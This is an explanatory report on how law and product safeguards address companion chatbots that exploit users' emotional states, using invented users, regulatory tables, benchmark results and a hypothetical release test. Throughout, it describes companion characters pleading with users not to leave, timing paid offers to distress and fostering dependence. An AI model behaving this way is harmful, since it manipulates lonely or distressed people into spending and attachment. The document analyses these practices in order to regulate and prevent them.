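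Utah has the most direct US rule. Its law bars the supplier of a mental health chatbot from using what users type to decide which products to advertise or how to present the advertisements. It also restricts selling or sharing users' messages. An advertisement inside the conversation must be clearly labeled and disclose any sponsorship.

The Utah law applies only if the company presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. The law might therefore cover a character called "Therapist" but not Denise's companion, which the company sells as a friend, even if she tells both the same things.

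### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act comes closest to the practice this assessment is concerned with. It bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities in a way that distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A regulator must prove every element, and the advertisement for a short-term loan that Denise saw is a good test:

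| Element | Applied to Denise's loan advertisement |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Met if an AI system chose or timed the advertisement |
| The system exploits a vulnerability | Needs evidence that the choice depended on her circumstances |
| The vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Her arrears may qualify, but her grief probably doesn't |
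| The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour | She takes a loan she would otherwise have refused |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | An expensive loan could leave her further behind with the rent |

The third element excludes many of the troubles people describe to a companion app. *Recital 29*, in the law's preamble, lists people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of people in a vulnerable social or economic situation. The European Commission's guidelines accept that temporary circumstances such as unemployment or serious debt can count, but exclude loneliness and similar troubles that anyone may experience. Disability means a long-term impairment, so lasting depression might qualify, but a few bad weeks after a funeral would not.

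The guidelines explain "distortion" mainly for Article 5(1)(a), a neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques. There it goes beyond persuasion and means substantially reducing a person's ability to make an informed decision. The regulator needs to show a plausible causal link but doesn't have to prove intent, which matters when software learns to sell to distressed people without anyone having planned it.

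The harm must be significant, and it can be physical, psychological or financial. A loan that causes Denise to lose her flat would surely meet that standard. A $1.99 pack of coins would not, and a regulator might struggle to show that even a yearly plan does.

Article 5(1)(a) may suit companion apps better because it doesn't require a listed vulnerability. One of the guidelines' examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. Another is a chatbot that exploits emotional dependency in advertisements to push people into very harmful financial decisions. A regulator would still have to show the distortion of behaviour and the harm, and that the technique was subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative.

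Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice outside the AI Act's bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR or other laws.

### Using the state to set a price

EU law generally allows personalised prices. Since 2022, online sellers have had to tell consumers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price, and the GDPR limits the data they can use. If an app charged Denise more because she was lonely, a notice might satisfy the disclosure rule, but the company would still have to justify using her messages for that purpose under the GDPR.

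Article 13 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban profiling-based prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The seller wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out.

That threshold could leave much profitable profiling outside the ban. In the earlier pricing example, charging distressed users more was profitable even though a third of the classifier's flags were wrong. The company could argue that this error rate falls short of reasonable certainty, and its argument would be stronger with the weaker classifier built from ordinary ChatGPT histories. A company could also avoid the ban by letting a model set prices without labelling anyone "vulnerable".

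New York requires only disclosure. A business that sets a price using an algorithm and a customer's personal data must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state can seek up to $1,000 per violation. Some discounts for people who already have a subscription contract are exempt, so an assessor should check whether the user was on a free or paid plan.

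The notice is the same whether the algorithm used Denise's postcode or her husband's death. It would alert an assessor that the price is worth testing, but Denise couldn't tell from it that her grief had affected what she paid. If the app used her messages only to decide when to make a fixed-price offer, the company could argue that it didn't owe her a notice.

### Using the state to hold attention

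Manipulative goodbyes don't cost users money directly, so they are hard to fit into consumer law. In the EU, regulators have to show that a practice is likely to affect a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something. The Commission already interprets this to include the decision to keep using a service. The Digital Fairness Act would write that interpretation into law (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*).

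The proposal would also ban manipulative interfaces on any business's site or app, not just on online platforms. It would outlaw ten practices in all circumstances, including repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. A character might break that rule by begging Denise to stay three times in a row, but probably not by asking once, "You're leaving already?"

Article 17 deals with addictive design, and covers engagement streaks and certain AI interactions that encourage compulsive use. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the term "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before this autumn. Companies would mostly have to let users switch these features off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models.

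Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that this repeats the mistake of cookie banners by making users protect themselves. She is an adviser at European Digital Rights, a campaign group, so one would expect her to want stricter rules. But her objection seems especially strong for companion apps, because a user attached to a character has to decide to make it less attentive. She also argues that an off switch should not become a defence for features that are already manipulative.

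California and New York regulate companion apps directly, but neither state's companion law restricts profiling or selling. New York requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during long ones. California requires a similar notice if a reasonable person could think the chatbot was human. When operators know a user is a minor, California also requires them to take measures against sexually explicit images and to remind the user every three hours to take a break.

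Both states also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. California requires operators to publish the procedure and, from July 2027, to report each year how many referrals they make. People harmed by a violation of California's law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

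An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but the legislature removed that restriction. Denise's app could therefore send her pleading messages every night and comply with both laws. To follow the crisis rules, a company must detect signs of suicidal thinking, but neither law stops it from using those signs to sell something. Other laws, such as Washington's, would have to prevent that.

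The FTC could treat a manipulative goodbye or upgrade screen as unfair or deceptive. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that three organisations asked the FTC in January 2025 to act against Replika over alleged fake testimonials and manipulative sales tactics. These allegations come from the organisations' complaint, not from a case brought by the FTC.

China has gone furthest in regulating relationships between users and chatbots. Since 15 July 2026, it has barred companies from letting companion chatbots encourage emotional reliance or have virtual relationships with minors. Companies must also alert a user's emergency contact if they detect an emotional crisis. Hutchinson (2026) describes these rules in *China bans romantic relationships with AI companions*, citing a Wall Street Journal report. The headline overstates the rules, which restrict what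 companies may encourage but don't ban all adult romance with chatbots.

The Chinese rules require companies to infer users' emotions, since a company can't alert anyone to a crisis it hasn't detected. A draft from December 2025 would have required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, while limiting how they could share conversations with others.

### A discounted upgrade after a break-up

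Marcus, another invented user, is on the free plan of a companion app. At 10:40 pm he writes that his girlfriend has left him. Six minutes later the app offers him a yearly plan for $60 instead of $100, "until midnight". He buys it and regrets it in the morning.

The regulator first has to find out whether mentioning the break-up triggered the offer. Suppose the app shows every free user this discount once a night, at a random time between 10 pm and midnight. Of 10,000 users who mentioned a break-up during those hours, roughly 830, or about one in 12, would then see the discount within ten minutes by chance.

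If the logs show 2,000 such cases, chance is no longer a good explanation, but there could still be an innocent one. People whose partners have just left them may write a lot, and the app may show the offer to anyone who sends 20 messages. The regulator should compare these people with users who wrote just as much about something happier. It should also ask for the code or settings that trigger the offer, which could show directly whether the app responds to distress or to the number of messages.

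Three designs would look the same on Marcus's screen:

- **A message limit.** The app makes the offer after 20 messages, whatever they are about.
- **A distress trigger.** The app labels the conversation "relationship loss" and the label triggers the offer.
- **A sales prediction.** A model estimates who is likely to buy and has learned that messages like his are a good sign, but it stores no label.

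The message limit might still be manipulative, but it isn't emotional profiling. With either of the other designs, a regulator could consider these laws:

| Law | What the regulator would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The company used his message for marketing without a valid legal basis, or used sensitive data without explicit consent | Deciding whether the message is sensitive |
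| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The company knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair his judgement, in a way likely to change an average consumer's decision | Seriousness and knowledge |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | A listed vulnerability, exploitation, distortion and significant harm | A break-up isn't a listed vulnerability, and $60 is a small loss |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | He could have closed the offer |
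| FTC Act, deception | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable people about something important to them | Finding the misleading claim |
| New York pricing law | An algorithm used his data to set the price, without a notice | Showing that his data affected the price, not just the timing |
| Utah's law | The app is a mental health chatbot and used his message to tailor the advertisement | Proving that it counts as a mental health chatbot |

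The GDPR is probably the best starting point in Europe because the regulator doesn't have to prove that Marcus lost anything. A break-up isn't health data, but the word "girlfriend" could still bring his message under the stricter rules, because the 2022 court ruling found that naming someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation. That would be a slightly odd way to protect him, since the company exploited his distress and not his orientation. Even if the stricter rules didn't apply, the company would have to justify using a private conversation to time a sale.

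The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive better fits the wrong of exploiting a user's distress. Its rules on aggressive selling list the exploitation of a "specific misfortune or circumstance" that impairs a customer's judgement, if the trader is aware of it. The distress trigger would be strong evidence of awareness because the company wrote it. If the company used the sales prediction instead, it could reply that nobody knew about the break-up. That defence would be weaker if the company's own tests had shown that most sales made using the model were to people in distress.

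It is less clear that a break-up is serious enough. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that loneliness, exhaustion or emotional distress can make anyone vulnerable for a time. The Digital Fairness Act would recognise vulnerability caused by circumstances, but would still require the circumstances to be grave enough to impair judgement. A regulator would have an easier case if the user had said he couldn't stop crying than if he had mentioned the break-up in passing.

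In the US, an unfairness case would depend on scale. Under the FTC's longstanding policy, a small loss can count as substantial injury if many people suffer it, but emotional harm alone ordinarily doesn't. If 10,000 people bought the plan in similar circumstances, they would have spent $600,000, though the FTC could count only the purchases caused by the offer's timing. It would also have to explain why the buyers couldn't have refused. It might point to the design of the offer, for example if the character pleaded with Marcus when he tried to close it.

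The table omits California's SB 243 and New York's companion law because the offer breaks neither. In Utah, a mental health chatbot may use a person's messages to decide whether to advertise itself, so even a therapy app could show Marcus an offer to upgrade. The app would break the law if it also used his messages to customise the wording, such as by promising that his companion would never leave him.

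The easiest violation to prove may be a false statement unrelated to the break-up. If the $60 price is still available the next day, "until midnight" was false. EU law bans such false deadlines in all circumstances, and the FTC could treat one as deception. The FTC could also treat a false promise in the privacy policy never to use chats for marketing as deception. A regulator could win on either point without establishing what the app inferred about Marcus, but the company could then correct the wording and keep timing its offers the same way.

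## Designing safeguards and testing that they work

To stop an app like Marcus's from timing offers by a user's mood, a product team has to change what data the sales software can access and what it can do. The team needs some safeguards that respond to detected distress, though these fail whenever the detection fails. It also needs safeguards such as a spending cap, which protect everyone without inferring anyone's emotional state.

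### Separating safety from selling

An app should use distress labels to offer crisis help, not to sell. The team can keep the labels in a separate database that the crisis response system can read but the advertising, pricing and retention systems can't. Before making an offer, those three systems would send a request to a small gatekeeper program, which would return only a yes or no on whether the offer is allowed.

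The company also has to limit its own rights over the data. AI Accountability Lab found that the policies of Linky and Nomi allowed the use of personal data for "any purpose", which would include using it to sell to people in distress.

Labelling a user as distressed must also lead to some help. Brigham and colleagues typed "im depressed" into the 30 companion apps they tested and got only the character's reply. Low mood isn't necessarily a crisis, so the apps may have had crisis features that this message didn't trigger. Seven apps' terms of service directed people in crisis to suitable help, but few users would look there.

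Access logs help to prove the separation. They should record which person or program opened each label, when and why. An auditor also needs a record of bulk exports, because someone who copied the whole database could keep reading the copy without appearing in the log again.

The team can test this more directly by creating pairs of test accounts with identical conversations, attaching a distress label by hand to one account in each pair, and turning the gatekeeper off. If prices, notifications or offers differ consistently between the accounts in each pair, the label is reaching a system used for selling.

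This test can't detect a sales model that infers distress directly from the messages, so the team also has to keep the text of sensitive conversations away from that model. The gatekeeper's refusals can also reveal who is distressed, because if it refuses offers only to distressed users, a list of refusals is a list of distressed users. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are distressed and it refuses offers to all of them. If it also refuses offers to 190 others at random, only about one in five of the refused users is distressed. That is still four times the rate among all users, so the company should delete the refusal records quickly too.

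If data on users' distress is kept separate from data on their spending, the company loses some sales and research becomes harder, because finding out whether the product harms people requires linking the two. A small audit team can do this with temporary, logged access.

### Limiting what the app remembers

A company can't misuse or sell a conversation it has deleted, but users value a companion's memory of past conversations. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion would bring up small details from days earlier, which made her feel that he cared about her.

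A companion's forgetting can also burden users. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, one user repeatedly reminded a character of things it kept forgetting, which the study calls emotional labour. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, another user complained to a companion that it no longer sent "messages, gifts, flowers, and poems".

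The team can reduce this drawback by setting different limits for different kinds of memory. Denise's character could remember her sister's birthday until Denise deletes it. The system could delete its guess that Denise is lonely when the session ends, since she never asked anyone to record it.

Companies need to keep crisis signals somewhat longer, because danger can emerge over several conversations. Under a California proposal described by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a chatbot would warn the user after a first credible sign of crisis. The warning would explain that a second sign within 72 hours would pause the chatbot until a person had reviewed the case. That gives a company a reason to keep the signal for three days, but not for a year. However, the pause could make the chatbot unavailable while someone is in danger, and the warning might teach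 people to hide what they feel.

Deleting a message may leave behind a summary, a backup or a model trained on it. The team can test for this by telling the app an invented street name, waiting until the retention limit has passed, and searching every database for the name. A search won't show whether a model has learned from the message, so the team should keep sensitive chats out of training.

### Pausing offers and price tests

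The gatekeeper should block upgrade offers, sponsored recommendations and price experiments during sensitive conversations. This includes random price tests, because the company could learn from the results what distressed people are willing to pay.

Free-message limits need the same treatment. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had an AI boyfriend who blocked her when they argued. Winning him back quickly used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. An app could let users finish a sensitive conversation for free. Some people might pretend to be upset to get free messages, but that would probably cost the company little.

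The pause on offers should last beyond the current conversation, which is all that OpenAI's placement exclusions for ChatGPT cover. A three-day pause, the same length as the crisis window, would also protect some later chats.

Detection will still miss people. The classifier in the earlier examples would miss 40 of 200 distressed users and block offers to 80 people who were fine. A company can avoid both errors by keeping all offers on a shop page that users open themselves. The company would then lose impulse purchases from everyone, which is probably why few would choose this without pressure.

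### Accepting the first goodbye

When a user says goodbye, the companion should say goodbye and stop. This safeguard doesn't require inferring the user's mood, and Flourish has shown that it is practical. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions also accept the end of a relationship gracefully.

The app should make an exception for users who may be suicidal. "Goodbye" can be a suicidal person's last message, so the crisis check has to run before the character says farewell. If the check finds signs of danger, the character should offer help. The team should have people review these cases, because a loose definition of danger would give the company an excuse to keep anyone who sounds sad in the conversation.

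The rule has to cover buttons and screens as well as chat. When the researcher tried to leave a chat, two of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues tested showed a plea from the companion suggesting that leaving would be "cruel". Replika's deletion screen showed the character with crossed arms and the words "Is this the end?" According to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), Character.AI displayed a pop-up that began "you sure about this?" when users started to delete their accounts. Apps can reasonably ask users to confirm a deletion, since users could lose years of chats, but a neutral sentence is enough for that.

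Blocking one tactic may lead a company, or its training process, to another. The companions that Chen and Hiniker studied ended nearly every reply with a question, which discourages people from saying goodbye. An app could also let users leave, then send a pleading notification ten minutes later. The team should therefore measure how many notifications follow a goodbye and what share of replies end in a question.

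Complaints won't reveal every failure, because users don't notice some tactics. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says regulators might want to define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable.

### Capping spending and allowing refunds

A monthly spending cap limits the damage when every other safeguard fails. In the earlier invented example, 13,900 Talkie users spent about $270 each over nine months. A cap of $20 a month would have limited each user to $180 over that period. The company would have lost a considerable amount, at least a sixth of what its paying users spent.

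In a randomised trial with 4,328 customers of an online gambling company, prompting people to set a deposit limit did not reduce their losses (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019). Customers could choose any limit, so the result is stronger evidence against optional caps than against fixed ones. A companion app could start everyone on a low spending cap and make any increase wait three days, so that users can't raise it immediately when they are distressed.

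A cooling-off period applies after the purchase. If Marcus had seven days to cancel his yearly plan by tapping one button, he could get a full refund if he regretted buying it the next morning. Some people would use the paid features for six days and then ask for their money back. The larger risk is that the character pleads with users to keep the plan, so users should be able to get refunds on a screen where it doesn't appear.

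A spending cap can also push users towards other ways of getting currency. Six of the 30 apps gave users currency for watching advertisements, and three gave it for time spent in the app. A user who reached the cap could keep going by watching more advertisements, so the cap would limit the money they spent but not the time. The team should therefore limit these rewards as well.

### Reminding users that they are talking to a machine

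California and New York require some reminders, but the best direct evidence suggests that a simple notice does very little. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no banner or one of three:

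| Banner | Trust in the chatbot | Stated likelihood of returning | Influence of its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| A warning that it may agree with users who are wrong | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | No detectable change |
| The same, plus a warning about harm to relationships and well-being | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | No detectable change |

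The stronger warnings lowered trust and the likelihood of returning by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people felt just as sure they had been right and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment covered one short conversation, so it can't show how repeated reminders affect someone who is already attached.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to software, and may confide in it because it won't judge them. Reminding an isolated person that their only source of support isn't human could make them feel lonelier. In the most extreme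 case, the researchers fear, it could encourage someone to see death as a way to join the chatbot.

This argument draws on related research, and nobody has yet tested it in a trial of reminders. Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, supports the first part of the argument. She told Karpas that almost all the users in her team's research know they are talking to AI.

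AI Accountability Lab agrees that a single fixed notice does little, because people stop noticing it, but proposes warnings triggered by time or by the intensity of the messages. Most apps don't yet have even a fixed notice. Brigham and colleagues saw AI disclaimers in 14 of 30 apps. Nine apps put them at the top of the chat, where new messages pushed them out of view, and only two kept them visible throughout.

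The timing of reminders also matters. A reminder after three hours of continuous use would reach almost nobody on OpenCharacter, where people spent an average of about 30 minutes a day.

Changing how the chatbot talks may work better than interrupting it with a banner. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents compared a "relational" chatbot, which talked like a friend, with a "transparent" one. They felt less close to the transparent one (2.83 compared with 3.62) and trusted it slightly less, but found it about as helpful. A company that made this change would lose some of the attachment that brings users back, which may be why it would prefer a banner.

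A team that must remind users that their companion isn't real should keep the reminders brief and, where the law allows, withhold them while a user is in crisis. It could also test reminders to take a break, which OpenAI has added to ChatGPT for long sessions. These give users something to do without mentioning that the companion isn't real.

### Benchmarks of dependence and boundaries

A team can use a benchmark to test whether a model encourages dependence before releasing it. The broadest recent one is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026). One language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model under test, and another judges whether a particular behaviour appeared. Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

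The part on emotional dependence covers three desirable behaviours, such as giving support without claiming personal affection, and twelve harmful ones, such as using pet names or undermining the user's other relationships. On average, the ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 62.8% of tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 35.0%.

The choice of model makes a large difference. Across all topics in the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Terra avoided harmful behaviours in 68.4% of tests and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 29.8%. A small developer who picks the cheapest model may therefore end up with an app that behaves harmfully in ways a banner won't fix.

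Earlier benchmarks point to similar weaknesses. *INTIMA* (2025) found that models set fewer boundaries as users became more vulnerable, when a safeguard should do the opposite. In *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests companionship in English and Chinese, models made for role-play ranked near the bottom even though they were the most immersive. A company that adds a persona to a general model should repeat the tests with the persona on, because the original model's good score may not apply to the new version.

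Developers also publish their own results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update, gives the share of replies that followed its policies in long simulated conversations with deliberately difficult users:

| Topic | Previous model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

OpenAI considered only the fall on self-harm statistically significant. That fall means the share of bad replies tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. If bad replies occurred independently, the chance of at least one in a ten-reply conversation would rise from 29% to 65%. They probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both chances lower.

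OpenAI released the model anyway. It said its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy. Both results could be correct, because real conversations are much easier for the model to handle than these tests. But crises are rare enough that an online experiment could easily miss a change in how the model handles them.

### Age checks and users who move elsewhere

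Age restrictions prevent harm only if the company can tell who is a minor. Of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues tested, 24 had an adult rating, and five of those never confirmed the user's age inside the app. None of the five was among the ten most reviewed apps. Many of the others relied on the user's word or a date of birth, and a child can easily lie about either.

Stronger age checks create a privacy risk. Character.AI and Jupi AI offered optional checks by outside firms, which use a photo or face scan and an identity document. A leak could connect someone's real name and face to their use of a companion app. A company can reduce the risk by having the outside firm return only "over 18" or "under 18" and delete the documents.

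A company can give minors a more restricted version instead of excluding them. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to role-play romantically with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. On OpenAI's hard test cases for under-18s, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% on emotional reliance, slightly below the previous model, and 80.8% on eating disorders, up from 63.5%. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra applies its boundaries for under-18s more consistently. Restricted modes can still fail. Brigham and colleagues cite a risk assessment in which Grok's "Kids mode" produced sexual and violent content after prolonged use.

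Character.AI went further in late 2025 and banned open-ended chat for under-18s, as *CompanionBench* notes. A ban like this may send some teenagers to smaller apps with weaker protections. The five adult-rated apps without an age check are examples of such apps, but they aren't evidence that banned teenagers move to them. One adult participant in Chen and Hiniker's study chose Kindroid over Replika and Nomi because it allowed explicit images, and then liked another app because it allowed even more.

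Video games offer a partial comparison. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed 7 billion hours of play and found no sign that China's 2019 limits on minors' gaming time had reduced heavy play, though their data couldn't separate minors from adults.

The risk that teenagers will move to other apps isn't a good reason to leave a popular one unprotected, since many may not bother to look for a replacement. A company planning a ban should survey affected users beforehand and again some months later, asking which apps they use and whom they talk to. It should also give them notice and a way to save their chats.

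### A release test for vulnerable users

All these safeguards can fail after an update, so the team needs a test that can stop a release. In a hypothetical example, a company tries a new version on 20,000 users for a month. A questionnaire has identified 1,000 of them as distressed or dependent, and these users have agreed to let the company link their answers to the trial results. Because real crises are rare, the team also runs 400 simulated ones. In 80 of these, the simulated user is attached to the companion character and only hints at danger.

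| Measure | Limit | Everyone | Vulnerable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers per 100 distressed conversations | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Messages sent after the first goodbye | 0.5 | 0.47 | 2.0 |
| Average monthly spending by the heaviest 1% | $100 | $90 | $240 |
| Missed crises | 5% | 4% | 12.5% |

The release passes all four tests on average but fails three of them for the vulnerable group. That group accounts for only 10,000 of the 100,000 goodbyes, so its average of 2.0 messages, compared with 0.3 for everyone else, doesn't raise the overall average enough to fail the test. The first row shows that the gatekeeper is working, so a team that checked only for badly timed offers would have approved the release.

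The limits are a matter of judgement, but the team can give reasons for them. People in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment sent an average of 0.23 messages after a neutral farewell, so a limit of 0.5 allows for ordinary politeness. The team should set the limits before seeing any results, apply them to each group separately, and record the name of anyone who overrides one.

The heaviest 1% of the vulnerable group is only ten people, and a single big spender could produce the $240, so someone should look at all ten accounts. The ten missed crises out of 80 are better evidence because, even allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 7% and 22%, which is still over the limit.

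Suppose a team tests a safeguard by counting offers in conversations that the detector labels as distressed. If the detector starts labelling fewer conversations this way, the count may fall even as more people see offers while distressed. To catch this, people should label a random sample of all conversations independently of the detector. A chatbot that treats every sad message as an emergency would miss no crises, so the team should also count unnecessary crisis responses.

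Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' results show a similar pattern in real models. The models did better with teenagers than with adults overall, but in the dependence tests they showed the desirable behaviours in 58.9% of conversations with teenagers and 66.7% with adults. The benchmark's totals imply about 90 conversations in each age group, so the gap is roughly seven conversations and could be due to chance. A team that found such a gap should run more conversations before deciding.

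The test should include a measure of dependence, although the standard questionnaires may not be enough. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that current measures of AI dependence didn't match young adults' own sense of how dependent they were. The team can ask users directly whether they feel dependent and whether they have cut back on seeing other people.

A month-long test may also be too short. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The company should keep some users on the old version after the release and repeat the comparison after three and six months.
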